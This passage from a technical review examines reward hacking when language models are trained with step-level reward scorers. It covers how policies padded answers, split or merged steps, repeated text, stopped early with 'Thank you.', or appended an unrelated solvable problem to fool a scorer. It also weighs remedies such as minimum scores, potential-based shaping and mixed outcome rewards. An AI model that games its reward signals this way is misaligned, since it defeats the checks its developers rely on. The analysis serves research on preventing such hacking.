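Cheng and colleagues trained their scorer on the human step labels of PRM800K. They then trained three policies on about 8,000 MATH problems, with 64 questions per training step and eight answers to each question. They measured average accuracy on five sets of competition-level problems. The model they studied most closely, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, started at 39.5%.

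With summed scores and no outcome reward, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the average was around 30%. It collapsed at the same point when a tenth of the questions also had an outcome reward. The min-form with step scores alone averaged 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from outcome rewards alone. The sum and the minimum were tested with the same scorer, data and policy, so the comparison between them is clean. The 49.3% slightly overstates performance, since each reported score comes from the best checkpoint saved during training.

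Another group also found an advantage for the min-form. Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained the same base model with PURE on a different set of questions, without outcome rewards. The model averaged 48.0% on the same five benchmarks, compared with about 41% to 42% for models trained with the two step scorers that had led to repetition.

But the min-form only delays the hacking. At step 270 of Cheng and colleagues' run, the step reward rose while accuracy on the training questions fell sharply. The same thing happened in every run that relied on step scores alone. By the time accuracy fell, the policy had learned to write almost nothing. Taking the minimum does not penalize this, as answer C in the earlier table suggests.

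PURE's formula also has a flaw that may not show in its results. Like Delta, it makes the reward at one step depend on later steps, because every softmax weight depends on all the scores in the answer. When scores are positive, a step can get more credit for being worse. In answer A, the third step scores 0.8 and gets a credit of 0.54 at $T = 0.1$. If it scored 0.95, its credit would fall to 0.41, because a higher score gets a smaller weight. Subtracting 1 from every score, so that none is positive, would restore the right order. Cheng and colleagues' scorer gives wrong steps negative scores, so the flaw should mostly affect comparisons between good steps.

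### Averages, products and repetition

Other training runs confirm that bounding the total is necessary but not sufficient. *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers* (2026) compared using the minimum step score with using the mean on medical exam questions, with all other settings the same. Under the mean, the step reward approached 1.0 while accuracy ended 0.9 points below the untrained model's, because the policy could raise the mean by adding strong steps without correcting a weak one. Under the minimum, accuracy stayed above the untrained model's. Averaging can fail even when combined with an outcome reward. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that policies trained this way break simple operations into more and more sub-steps.

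Multiplying step scores should be safer than averaging them, because an extra step can never raise a product of probabilities, but no way of combining scores can correct a scorer that approves too readily. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained only on such products solved 14.2% of 500 MATH problems, while one trained on outcomes solved 39.8%. For a 7-billion-parameter policy, the two methods were nearly level, at 61.0% and 61.7%. The hacked answers were neatly numbered and wordy, with a basic error somewhere in the reasoning. On a set of hard questions, the scorer used in training gave them 0.51 on average, and a different step scorer gave them 0.03.

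Answers can also keep getting longer when padding doesn't raise the reward. In *Step-GRPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues trained a small model on a mixture of outcome, format and step rewards, and combined the step scores by minimum, mean or maximum. Answers became steadily longer under all three. Extra steps can't raise a minimum, so some of that growth probably came from the model getting more questions right by reasoning for longer. A rising step count is therefore weak evidence of hacking unless accuracy stalls. The paper's own rule, which weights the steps by an attention formula, made answers shorter later in training. Li and colleagues credit the attention weights, but the formula also divides the reward by ln(n + e), where n is the number of steps. An average score of 0.9 becomes 0.47 in a four-step answer and 0.29 in a twenty-step one. This length penalty could account for much of the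 effect.

Repetition can return even under the min-form. Cheng and colleagues trained a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model with the min-form, outcome rewards on a tenth of the questions, and double weight on the step scores. Until step 360, only wrong answers were long and repetitive. At step 361, the first long, repetitive answers that still ended correctly appeared, and the outcome reward reinforced them. Training had collapsed by step 365.

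Giving no outcome reward to answers that a text-matching measure flagged as repetitive hardly helped, because the policy switched to repeating itself in near-synonyms, which the measure couldn't detect. Using the minimum step score doesn't prevent repetition either, because a correct step that repeats an earlier one doesn't lower the minimum. Anything else that rewards repetition even slightly can then make it spread.

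## Splitting steps, merging steps and stopping early

The rules for combining step scores take the steps as given, but the policy writes the marks that separate them. Cheng and colleagues end a step at every blank line, *ScalePRM* looks for a pair of tags around each step, and other systems instruct the policy to write "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. These marks are ordinary tokens, so training makes them more or less probable like any others. Because the policy writes both these marks and the end-of-text token that finishes the answer, it controls how many scores it gets, how much text each score covers and which score comes last.

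The wrong answer to the pencil problem contains the error "36 − 8 = 26". Suppose a scorer gives 0.9 to a step without a mistake and 0.2 to a step that makes or repeats one. The policy can write this answer as one step, as three, or as six by adding "There are 3 boxes", "Each box holds 12" and "She gives away 8" as separate steps.

| Division | Step scores | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Steps before the first error |
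|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Three steps | 0.9, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.43 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Six steps | 0.9 four times, 0.2 twice | 4.0 | 0.67 | 0.2 | 4 |

The reasoning is equally wrong in all three rows. The sum and the mean rise because the number of sound steps grows while the mistake stays in the same two steps. The minimum doesn't change, as long as the scorer catches the mistake each time. The last column matters for a method that doesn't add up scores.

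### Rewarding the text before the first error

*Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a step scorer only to find the first mistake in a wrong answer, so that the correct steps before it can go unpenalized. Among 3,000 wrong answers from early in training, the scorer found at least one correct step before the first error in 88%, and the steps before the error made up 34% of the answer on average.

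They also tested whether these openings were useful. The policy made 32 full attempts at each of 30 competition problems from AIME 2025, then wrote 32 continuations from the sound opening of each wrong attempt. The continuations solved eight problems that none of the full attempts had solved. The comparison favors the openings, though, because a problem could get up to 1,024 continuations but only 32 full attempts.

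Their method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), gives each token of an answer a credit of

$$A_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ \alpha & \text{if the answer is wrong and token } t \text{ comes before the first error} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

with α at 0.5. It then subtracts the average credit of the eight answers to the same question. The scorer, the Qwen model from earlier sections, rates only wrong answers, and the first step that scores below 0.8 counts as the first error. If the scorer finds no error in a wrong answer, the whole answer gets 0.

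The threshold of 0.8 is deliberately strict because placing the error too late rewards a wrong step, while placing it too early denies credit to some sound steps. On 1,700 wrong solutions from ProcessBench, the scorer placed the error too late in 7.3% of cases at a threshold of 0.8, against 14.6% at 0.5. At 0.8, it found the exact step in 63% of cases.

The number of steps rose sharply in VPPO's training, even though its reward seems to protect well against padding, since a wrong answer can never earn more than 0.5 and a correct one earns 1. The policy had learned to split a large step containing an error into many small ones, most of them correct, which moved the error later.

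Suppose all eight answers to a hard question are wrong, and each consists of one large step. No text comes before the error, so every token gets 0 and the policy learns nothing. Now suppose one of the eight has the same solution split into smaller steps, so that 60% of its tokens come before the wrong step. Those tokens get 0.5 each, so the answer's average credit is 0.3 and the group's is about 0.04. Subtracting the group average gives the tokens before the error an advantage of +0.46 and the rest −0.04.

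The incentive also exists on easier questions. If four of the eight answers are correct, an unsplit wrong answer gets −0.5 on every token. A split one gets −0.04 on the first 60% of its tokens and −0.54 on the rest. The total reward is bounded here, as with Delta in the previous section, but the update credits tokens one by one, and splitting increases the number of tokens that get credit.

Some splitting is intended, because smaller steps let the method separate sound work from the mistake more precisely. But splitting keeps earning reward after it stops being informative. Liu and colleagues show a policy that took 26 steps to solve an algebra problem about two functions. Step 1 restated the functions, steps 6 and 13 both restated the same given fact, and step 26 announced the answer. A policy trained with their remedy solved the problem in four steps. Both answers were correct, so the first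 policy's habit of splitting had spread beyond the wrong answers where it earned credit.

### Trimming the rewarded text

The remedy is to end the rewarded text slightly before the first error. Liu and colleagues tried shortening it by 200 tokens, by 10% of the answer's length, or by the length of the question. They argue that small steps written just before the error are then trimmed and no longer add to the rewarded text.

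That explanation isn't quite right. If the sound text grows by 40 tokens, the rewarded text also grows by 40 tokens, unless the sound text was already shorter than the cut. The extra credit goes to earlier text, though, and the newly split steps next to the error get none. So trimming probably weakens the incentive to split without removing it. Trimming did substantially reduce the number of steps.

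The table gives the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, on eight sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 20.2% |
| Outcome reward (GRPO) | 33.7% |
| Outcome reward, without dividing by the standard deviation | 34.0% |
| VPPO, all text before the error | 34.4% |
| VPPO, trimmed by 10% of the answer | 34.5% |
| VPPO, trimmed by 200 tokens | 34.9% |
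| VPPO, trimmed by the length of the question | 35.4% |

The third row is the fairest comparison for VPPO because both leave out a step in ordinary GRPO, which divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Leaving out the division helps a little by itself. Compared with that row, untrimmed VPPO gains 0.4 points and the best trimmed version gains 1.4. On two other models, the best version gained 1.0 and 1.5 points. Liu and colleagues seem to have picked the cut by comparing these same averages, which biases the results in favor of the chosen cut.

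Splitting therefore did little measurable harm, since the policy that wrote too many steps was still slightly more accurate than the one trained on outcomes. Splitting counts as reward hacking under the looser definition, because the policy earned credit through a shortcut, but hardly under the stricter one. Setting α too high did more harm. Accuracy stayed level for values from 0.3 to 0.7 but fell to 33.0% at 0.9, where a sound opening earns almost as much as a correct answer.

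Liu and colleagues also prove that credit for a correct opening can speed up learning in a problem of H steps, with two choices at each step and a single correct path. With 20 steps, random guessing finds the path about once in a million tries. The number of samples needed grows at least as fast as 2^H/H with an outcome reward alone, but only slightly faster than H with credit for the correct opening of each attempt. The proof, however, assumes that the scorer never misplaces an error, and it fixes the number of steps in advance, so the policy cannot move the boundaries between steps.

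They acknowledge that the method depends on the literal step markers and that their best cut may not suit other settings. They also call for a more principled remedy and for tests on more varied models, since all of theirs are from the Qwen3 family. This kind of splitting is new by the test for newness, because a scorer that rates a wrong answer only once, at the end, has no step boundary for the policy to move.

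*Break the Block* (2026) describes similar behavior in a diffusion language model, which fills in a block of text over several passes instead of writing one token after another. The model marks its own blocks, and its training reward depends on them. With a suitable cap on the number of markers, the blocks matched steps of reasoning, such as working out an increased value and then the profit. With a high cap, the model put markers in the middle of single calculations, and with no cap, it could raise its reward just by repeating the marker. A cap is a simple fix, but the developer has to guess how many steps a problem needs.

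### More steps under one rule, one step under another

*ScalePRM* used a scorer that writes a short check of every step, marks each step correct or incorrect, and ends with a verdict on the whole answer. The researchers turned these judgments into rewards in several ways. One rule gave 40% of the weight to the share of steps marked correct and 60% to the final verdict:

$$0.4 \cdot \frac{\text{correct steps}}{\text{all steps}} + 0.6 \cdot \text{verdict}$$

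If an answer has four steps and one is wrong, the share of correct steps is 0.75. If the policy splits the three correct steps into 19, the share rises to 0.95 and the reward rises by 0.08. The policy learned to do this. When asked for the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97, it used 19 steps after 80 rounds of training and 39 after 270. Both answers gave the correct sum, 70. The later answer used nine steps to convert the two numbers to base 10, while the earlier one used two.

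An approved answer always earns at least 0.6 and a rejected one at most 0.4, so approval affects the reward more than the share of correct steps does. But when the scorer approves all the answers to a question, their rewards differ only by that share, and GRPO turns even tiny differences into strong pressure. It divides by the standard deviation of the group, so if 15 of 16 answers have the same reward and one is slightly higher, that one gets an advantage of about 3.9, whether its lead is 0.1 or 0.001. This reward rule gave the lowest accuracy of the four that the researchers compared.

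Another rule was meant to update only the steps responsible for an answer's result. It made the steps marked correct more probable when the answer had a positive advantage, and the steps marked incorrect less probable when the advantage was negative. Without a penalty on the number of steps, answers grew even longer. The scorer did poorly on long solutions and marked few of their steps as wrong, so the update left most of a long wrong answer unpenalized.

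The opposite happened under a rule from earlier work, which *ScalePRM* calls the global step reward. An answer with K steps earns 1/K for each correct step and −1/K for each incorrect one. The procedure then subtracts the average step reward μ of all the answers to the question, divides by their standard deviation σ, and adds up the results from each step to the end. If every step is correct, the credit at the first step is

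$$K \cdot \frac{1/K - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{1 - K\mu}{\sigma}$$

If the other answers have five correct steps each, μ is about 0.2. A five-step answer then gets a credit of 0, a ten-step answer gets −1/σ, and a one-step answer gets 0.8/σ. Without a penalty to prevent it, the policy learned to put its entire solution into a single pair of tags. The researchers explain this by saying that one step earns 1/1 while many steps earn diluted rewards. Dilution reduces the credit of later steps, but the shares still add up to 1, so extra steps lower the total credit because μ is subtracted once per step.

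Cheng and colleagues ran into the same problem with a different reward. They first used a baseline that subtracted, at every step, the average step reward of the other answers. If that average is 0.2, a four-step answer with a total of 0.8 has an advantage of 0, and a one-step answer with the same total has +0.6. This baseline depended on the number of steps, which the policy chooses, so it worked as a fee for each step. (If the average were negative, the fee would become a bonus, and the policy would have a reason to split.)

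Because a blank line ended a step, the policy stopped writing blank lines. In one example, it had to find the median to the side of length 32 in a triangle with sides 34, 34 and 32. It wrote a long solution with no blank lines, placed the corners of the triangle in the wrong positions, and got √545, about 23.3, instead of 30. The scorer could give only one rating to the whole text, so the training lost the step-by-step feedback it was meant to provide. Replacing the baseline with one that subtracts the same amount from every token, however the policy divides its answer, stopped the collapse into a single step.

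Both collapses are new in the sense used here, because with one rating per answer, the baseline is subtracted once from every answer and merging steps gains nothing. They are also self-limiting, since once a policy always writes one step, its step scorer is rating finished answers.

### Extra text that fools a finished reading

Some exploits that seem to depend on manipulating steps work just as well on a scorer that reads only the finished answer. In one set of *ScalePRM* runs, the reward was only the scorer's final verdict, and the policy could write anything after its answer. It learned to attempt the question and then add an unrelated problem that it could solve. On a question about a woman's walk to a coffee shop, it answered 2.5 instead of 204 minutes, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −½ and repeated the same exercise. The scorer judged the added problem and gave the response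 a perfect 1.0.

With two versions of the scorer that check each step, the reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 rounds, while accuracy on competition problems fell to nearly zero. Training with a third version, which was trained to judge only the whole answer, also collapsed, but not until about round 400. The exploit therefore doesn't depend on checking steps, although checking them seems to have made it easier to find. The remedy was a format rule that gives a reward of 0 unless the answer has exactly one final result and nothing after it.

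Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained a model to compare two replies by writing critiques of them and then naming the better one. The model earned a reward of 1 for choosing correctly, plus a bonus if its critiques matched those a person had written. At first they measured the match by recall, the share of the person's points that the model had also made, and the model learned to write far too many critiques. They switched to F1, which also takes into account the share of the model's critiques that match. Later in training, the model began to write the same critique over and over. The bonus rose while the choices got worse, even though the model earned a bonus only when it chose correctly.

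Repetition can raise F1 if the judge counts each copy. If the person made two points and the model makes four, of which one matches, the model's F1 is 0.33, below the 0.5 it needs for the bonus. If it repeats the matching point five more times, six of its nine critiques match and F1 rises to 0.57. Wang and colleagues responded by telling the judge, a language model, to check first for repeated arguments. This may work better than the text-matching measure that failed in the previous section, since a language model can recognize a paraphrase. The judge reads each set of critiques once, after the model has finished, so this exploit doesn't depend on early scoring either.

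### Why "Thank you" scores well

Every policy that Cheng and colleagues trained on step scores alone ended up answering mathematics questions with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all.

This happens because the scorer rates each step without access to what follows. The scorer is a language model with a causal attention mask, so its output at each token can depend only on that token and the ones before it, and it scores each step at the step's end. At the end of "Thank you." its input is only the question and those two words. The words contain no error, and in ordinary solutions an empty opening remark is usually followed by some work, so a high score is reasonable for an opening. But the policy then writes the end-of-text token, so no further steps are scored and the opening's high score becomes the score for the whole answer.

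"Thank you." can deserve a high score under both common meanings of a step score. If the score measures correctness, the step deserves a high one because it contains no error. If the score measures value, the step can deserve a high one because a competent model that continued from there would probably still solve the problem. Tiwari and colleagues' policy, which answered every question with a single opening sentence, exploited a different scorer in the same way.

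Taking the minimum of the step scores removes the reward for padding, but it also makes stopping early more attractive, because further steps can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. Under the sum, a policy that stops early gives up the scores of the steps it doesn't write.

The test for newness gives a mixed result here. The blind spot doesn't depend on scoring along the way, because a single reading at the end gives the same high score, as with Tiwari and colleagues' opening sentence. But the pressure to exploit it partly comes from scoring along the way. If the reward were only the last step's score, an honest solution that ends well would do about as well as the greeting. The greeting would still score higher on hard questions, where honest attempts usually end in a wrong step with a low score.

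### What the remedies can reach

Each of the obvious remedies deals with some of these exploits and leaves others alone.

| Remedy | Splitting | Merging | Stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-length blocks | Prevents it | Prevents it | No effect |
| Score after the end-of-text token | No effect | No effect | Prevents it if the scorer has learned to mark down unfinished answers |
| Scorer that reads the whole answer | Happened anyway | Happened anyway | Should prevent it |
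| Outcome reward | Happened anyway | Weakens it only if accuracy falls | Prevented it in runs of 500 rounds |

If the system cuts every answer into fixed-length blocks, such as 100 tokens each, the policy can't change the step boundaries by adding markers or leaving out blank lines. None of the training runs above tried this with a learned step scorer. The closest evidence comes from Singh and colleagues, whose fixed cuts didn't make answers longer. However, their credits summed to zero within each answer, which alone removes the reward for length.

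Blocks have drawbacks too. A block can end in the middle of a calculation, and a scorer trained on complete steps has little basis for rating "36 − 8 =". The number of blocks still grows with the length of the answer, so the sum of their scores still rewards padding, and an answer that stops after two words still has only one block.

The end-of-text token is part of the text, so a scorer that gives its rating after that token can tell that nothing follows. Cheng and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the "Thank you" exploit inevitable with scorers that read from left to right. If the reward is the lowest rating, one low rating after the end-of-text token would be enough to give the greeting a low reward. But the scorer would have to learn this from answers that stop too soon, and collections of worked solutions contain few of them. That final rating would also be a learned outcome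 reward, with all the weaknesses of one.

Cheng and colleagues suggest scorers that read the whole answer before writing out their judgment, as the *ScalePRM* scorer does. Such a scorer can mark down "Thank you." because it has the complete answer, but it can't steer a model that is still writing. Reading the whole answer also didn't prevent step inflation, the collapse into one step or the appended problems. The format rule gives nothing to an answer without a final result, so it catches some of the same bad answers with less computation, but a bare guess would still pass it.

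An outcome reward is the only one of these remedies with direct evidence that it works against early stopping. Cheng and colleagues supplied known answers for 800 of their 8,000 training questions and relied on the step scorer for the rest. Training stayed stable, and average accuracy on five benchmarks reached 53.3%, against 49.3% without any known answers. The accuracy gain is less impressive than the stability, because it comes entirely from one benchmark of 40 problems, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%.

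It isn't obvious why known answers to a tenth of the questions were enough to prevent the collapse. Suppose a greeting earns 0.9 on every question, while an honest answer earns 0.5 from its lowest step score and is correct half the time. An outcome reward of 1 for correct answers on a tenth of the questions adds only 0.05 to the honest average, so the greeting still earns more. With numbers like these, the known answers would delay the collapse, but it might still happen in a longer run.

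Splitting is harder to discourage with an outcome reward. In VPPO, every question had a known answer and every correct answer earned 1, but the number of steps still grew, because an algebra problem solved in 26 steps earns the same outcome reward as one solved in four.

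## Keeping the outcome in charge: shaping rewards and mixed supervision

An outcome reward limits padding and early stopping only if it is large enough compared with the step scores, and the developer has to guess how large. A safer rule would ensure that step scores of any size cannot change which answer is best. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published a theorem that gives such a rule for reinforcement learning, known as potential-based shaping.

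### Step rewards that cancel out

Shaping means adding intermediate rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the 1999 paper, describes an experiment with a simulated bicycle. The researchers rewarded the learner for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around the starting point, because it earned a reward on part of every lap. Padding under the sum-form works similarly.

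The remedy is to give every state $s$ a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to pay the learner for changes in it. Riding away then costs as much as riding back earns. With a discount γ on later rewards, the added reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

By the theorem, a policy is best with these rewards if and only if it is best without them. Added rewards that depend only on the current move but lack this form will change the best policy in some task.

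The proof is short for finished answers without discounting. Write $s_0$ for the question, $s_k$ for the prefix after step $k$, and $s_K$ for the finished answer. If the outcome reward is $o$, the answer's total is

$$o + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\Phi(s_k) - \Phi(s_{k-1})\big] = o + \Phi(s_K) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potentials in between cancel, because each appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the developer also sets the potential of every finished answer to 0, the total is the outcome reward minus the potential of the question, Φ(s₀), which is the same for every answer to that question. The step scores then can't change the order of any two answers to the same question, however wrong the scores are. Padding an answer, splitting steps or merging them doesn't change the total.

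Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows why the condition on finished answers matters, using an example with two end states. One has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other has no reward but a potential of 1,000. Without discounting, entering the first gives 110 and entering the second gives 1,000, so the learner picks the one with no reward. This matters for language models because every finished answer is a different end state.

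Grześ points out that a state where the system runs out of time also counts as an end state, which for a language model includes an answer cut off at the length limit. Suppose the code sets the potential to 0 only when the policy writes the end-of-text token, the question has a potential of 0.5, and a rambling answer has a potential of 0.9 when it reaches the limit. The rambling answer earns 0.4, while a wrong answer that finishes properly earns −0.5. On questions it can't solve, the policy would do best by writing until it hits the limit.

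If the developer instead keeps the scorer's rating of the finished answer, the total becomes the outcome reward plus that rating, minus the constant. The policy would earn the same total if the scorer read the answer only once, at the end. By the test for newness, the total reward then has no new exploits, though the scorer's old weaknesses remain.

### What the guarantee costs

The same cancellation also removes most of the information in the step scores. If every step gets credit for its own reward and all later ones, and finished answers have a potential of 0, the credit for step $k$ is

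$$o - \Phi(s_{k-1})$$

The potential here depends only on the prefix before step $k$, which is already fixed when the policy writes the step. It therefore acts as a baseline, so the average update is exactly the same with the shaped rewards as with the outcome alone.

We can apply this to the two pencil answers, one that ends in 28 and one that goes wrong at "36 − 8 = 26". The potentials are invented, with 0.5 for the question, and the outcome reward is 1 or 0.

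| Step | Potential after the step (right / wrong answer) | Reward for the step, including the outcome | Credit with all later rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 / 0.6 | +0.1 / +0.1 | +0.5 / −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 / 0.1 | +0.3 / −0.5 | +0.4 / −0.6 |
| 3 | 0 / 0 | +0.1 / −0.1 | +0.1 / −0.1 |

The third column locates the mistake by rewarding "3 × 12 = 36" in both answers and penalizing the faulty subtraction. The last column penalizes the correct first step of the wrong answer almost as heavily as the mistake, as an outcome reward would.

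So a developer who wants the step scores to guide learning has to limit how much later reward each step is credited with, for instance by giving each step only its own reward. But then a wrong score can mislead training again. Suppose the scorer gives the prefix ending in "36 − 8 = 26" a score of 0.95. The three rewards of the wrong answer become +0.1, +0.35 and −0.95, which still add up to −0.5, so the guarantee holds for the total. With full credit, the mistaken step still gets −0.6. With credit for only its own reward, it gets +0.35, and the −0.95 goes to the closing step, "The answer is 26", which merely reports the result.

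Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, prove that potential-based shaping doesn't change the expected policy gradient and can make gradient estimates noisier. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that the expected gradient is also unchanged in undiscounted training where the dense reward is the log-probability that a model fine-tuned on demonstrations gives each token. Whether the noise rises or falls depends on how well the potential predicts the outcome. A good potential reduces it, as PPO's value function does, so a developer who already trains a value function may gain little from shaping.

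*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) makes the choice between full and short credit adjustable. The method uses the value function as the potential and multiplies each later shaped reward by another factor of λ, a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the average update is right however bad the value function is, but the updates are noisy. At λ = 0, each action gets only its own shaped reward, so the updates are much less noisy but biased unless the value function is exact. In the pencil example, the mistake that fooled the scorer gets positive credit whenever λ is below about 0.37. The risk is greater with a frozen step scorer, because its errors aren't corrected during training.

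This seems to contradict shaping's reputation for speeding up learning. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, explain the speed-up with a "reward horizon", which focuses exploration on a critical region of states. Much of the older work also used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate of the value of each action and updates it after every move. In Q-learning, shaping has exactly the same effect as starting with different estimates, as Gupta and colleagues recall from earlier work, and good starting estimates can help a lot. The update used for language models, which credits each token with all the reward that follows it, has no such estimates to improve.

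Gupta and colleagues propose to learn the mixture instead. An outer loop adjusts the weight on the extra rewards according to how well the resulting policy does on the original reward. If the extra rewards are misleading, the outer loop can reduce their weight to zero. Training can therefore use the information in the extra rewards while the original reward determines how much they count. But they tested the method on small problems and control tasks, and for a language model the outer loop would have to track how changes to the reward affect a very expensive training run.

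### Subtracting an answer's own average

*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2026) extends the shaping guarantee to step scorers with two simpler rules. The first, a version of generalized reward matching (GRM), subtracts the answer's mean step score from each step score. The adjusted scores sum to zero, so the answer's total reward equals its outcome reward.

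The second rule, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), changes step scores only where necessary. Let U* be the highest sum of step scores that any answer reaches. In a correct answer, ADOPS raises a step score if the answer would otherwise total less than U*. In a wrong answer, it lowers a step score if the total would otherwise reach U* + 1. The outcome reward adds 1 to correct answers only, so every correct answer finishes above every wrong one. For example, if U* is 18, a correct answer whose step scores total 3.5 is raised to 18, and the outcome reward brings it to 19. Wrong answers that total less than U* + 1 keep their scores, so a padded wrong answer can still rank above a short wrong one.

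Forbes and colleagues tested the rules on the VersaPRM dataset, which contains about 84,000 answers to 5,750 exam questions. Each line of reasoning is labeled 1 or −1, and each answer is marked correct or incorrect. For each question, they added each answer's step rewards to its outcome reward and identified the answers with the highest total. A wrong answer with the highest total is a false positive, since training on those rewards would encourage a policy to produce it. A correct answer below the highest total is a false negative.

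| Rule | Correct, at the top | Wrong, at the top (false positive) | Correct, below the top (false negative) | Wrong, below the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw step scores | 7.4% | 3.2% | 44.8% | 44.6% |
| Delta | 51.6% | 13.5% | 0.6% | 34.2% |
| Mean subtraction (GRM) | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |
| ADOPS | 52.2% | 0% | 0% | 47.8% |

Delta rewards each step with the difference between its score and the next. It seems to do worse than raw scores here because the percentages are shares of all answers, and far more answers tie for first under Delta, whose total depends only on the first step's score and the outcome. Among the answers ranked first, 21% are wrong under Delta and 30% under raw scores. Nearly every correct answer also stays at the top under Delta, so its false positives are probably mostly wrong answers that tie with correct ones, or that top a question with no correct answer in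 the dataset.

The zeros in the last two rows follow from the algebra and would appear in any dataset, because the total can't rank a wrong answer above a correct one when the adjusted scores add up to zero. The analysis shows that raw scores and Delta can rank answers wrongly, but it doesn't test the new rules in use. Forbes and colleagues trained no policy, and the step rewards were fixed labels that no policy had tried to exploit.

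In training, mean subtraction runs into the same trouble as Delta. The usual update credits step $t$ with the rewards from that step onward. If $F_k$ is the raw score of step $k$ and $\bar F$ is the answer's mean, the adjusted scores contribute

$$(t-1)\,\bar F - \sum_{k<t} F_k$$

to the credit of step $t$. The sum on the right is fixed before the policy writes step $t$, so it is harmless. But the mean depends on everything that comes later, and the formula multiplies it by the number of earlier steps. Take a wrong answer with ten honest steps that score 0.6 each, followed by ten filler steps that score 0.9. The mean is 0.75, so the first filler step gets a credit of 1.5, more than a correct answer's outcome reward of 1. The answer's total is still zero.

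The developer could avoid this by crediting every step with the whole total, but then each step gets only the outcome reward, so the step scores contribute nothing. The closest evidence from training is the run by Singh and colleagues in which step credits that summed to zero still did harm at a large weight.

### Known answers for a tenth of the questions

Mixed supervision gives up the guarantee and relies on the outcome reward to outweigh the step scores. The main evidence for it comes from runs by Cheng and colleagues in which a tenth of the questions had known answers. They report an average of 49.3% for their strongest policy when it was trained on step scores alone, but the five scores behind that figure average 48.3%, the same as training on outcomes alone. So for this policy, step scores alone did no better than checking answers, though they needed no known answers.

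That policy's gain from the mixture came from a single small benchmark, so the other two policies give better evidence that the mixture helps. The table shows average accuracy over the same five benchmarks, with the corrected figure for step scores alone.

| Starting model | Outcome reward on every question | Step scores alone | Step scores, and outcomes on a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
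| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

With Qwen2.5-7B, adding outcomes improved four of the five benchmarks, including a gain of 4.2 points on a set of 500 MATH problems. In all three cases the mixture also beat training that had ten times as many known answers. The comparison with step scores alone is imperfect, because Cheng and colleagues trained those runs at half the learning rate. A lower rate should delay a collapse, which makes the mixture's stability more convincing, but it could also have reduced the accuracy of the runs without outcomes.

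The outcome reward keeps training on track only if it has enough weight, and there is no formula for how much is enough. In the run by Cheng and colleagues that collapsed into repetition, the same tenth of the questions had known answers, but the step scores had twice the weight.

### Letting the outcome set the sign

*ERPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ties the extra credit more closely to the outcome. It keeps GRPO's advantage for the whole answer and adds a signal for each token, based on how much more probable the token is under the current policy than under a frozen reference model. It standardizes this signal against tokens at a similar point in the other answers and gives more weight to tokens where the policy was uncertain. Then it multiplies the result by the sign of the answer's advantage, which is +1 if the answer did better than the group's average and −1 if it did worse.

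Yu and colleagues call this outcome anchoring, and say that it penalizes even confident tokens if they lead to a wrong conclusion. This is true only of tokens with a positive signal. A standardized signal is negative for many tokens, and in a wrong answer the minus sign turns a negative signal into a bonus. The outcome therefore flips the sign of the extra credit, but doesn't by itself determine whether that credit is a bonus or a penalty.

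The extra credit's small weight, 0.2, probably protects training more than its sign does. If four of eight answers are correct, the outcome part of a token's advantage is +1 or −1, and the extra part can seldom reverse it. If only one is correct, the outcome part is −0.38 for tokens in wrong answers. With the extra signal scaled to a standard deviation of 1, a token two standard deviations below average would get +0.4 from it. If that token is in a wrong answer, it could end up with slightly positive credit before the final rescaling.

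The sign does have one clear benefit. If all the answers to a question are right or all are wrong, the advantage is zero, so its sign is also zero and the extra credit disappears. Under *ScalePRM*'s share-of-correct-steps rule, tiny differences in step scores turned into strong pressure in such groups.

Yu and colleagues also argue that the method prevents reward hacking because the final advantages in each group add up to zero, so credit can only move from one token to another. But reward hacking can still happen if credit moves towards the wrong tokens. GRPO's advantages always add up to zero across a group, and the GRPO policies that Tiwari and colleagues trained on step scores still learned to earn high rewards for wrong answers.

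Compared with GRPO, the method raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 8.8% to 9.3% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, from 12.2% to 14.1% for one with 3 billion, and from 19.4% to 20.7% for one with 7 billion. These comparisons test the whole method at once, so they don't show how much the sign contributes. They suggest that an extra signal this closely tied to the outcome does no great harm.

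### A scorer trained to predict the outcome

*Linking Process to Outcome*, by Zhang and colleagues, makes the opposite claim, that a well-built step scorer can train a policy stably without any outcome rewards. Their method, Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), trains a scorer to estimate $h(t)$, the probability that a solution first goes wrong at step $t$ if all the earlier steps are sound. The probability that the solution is still on track after step $t$ is then

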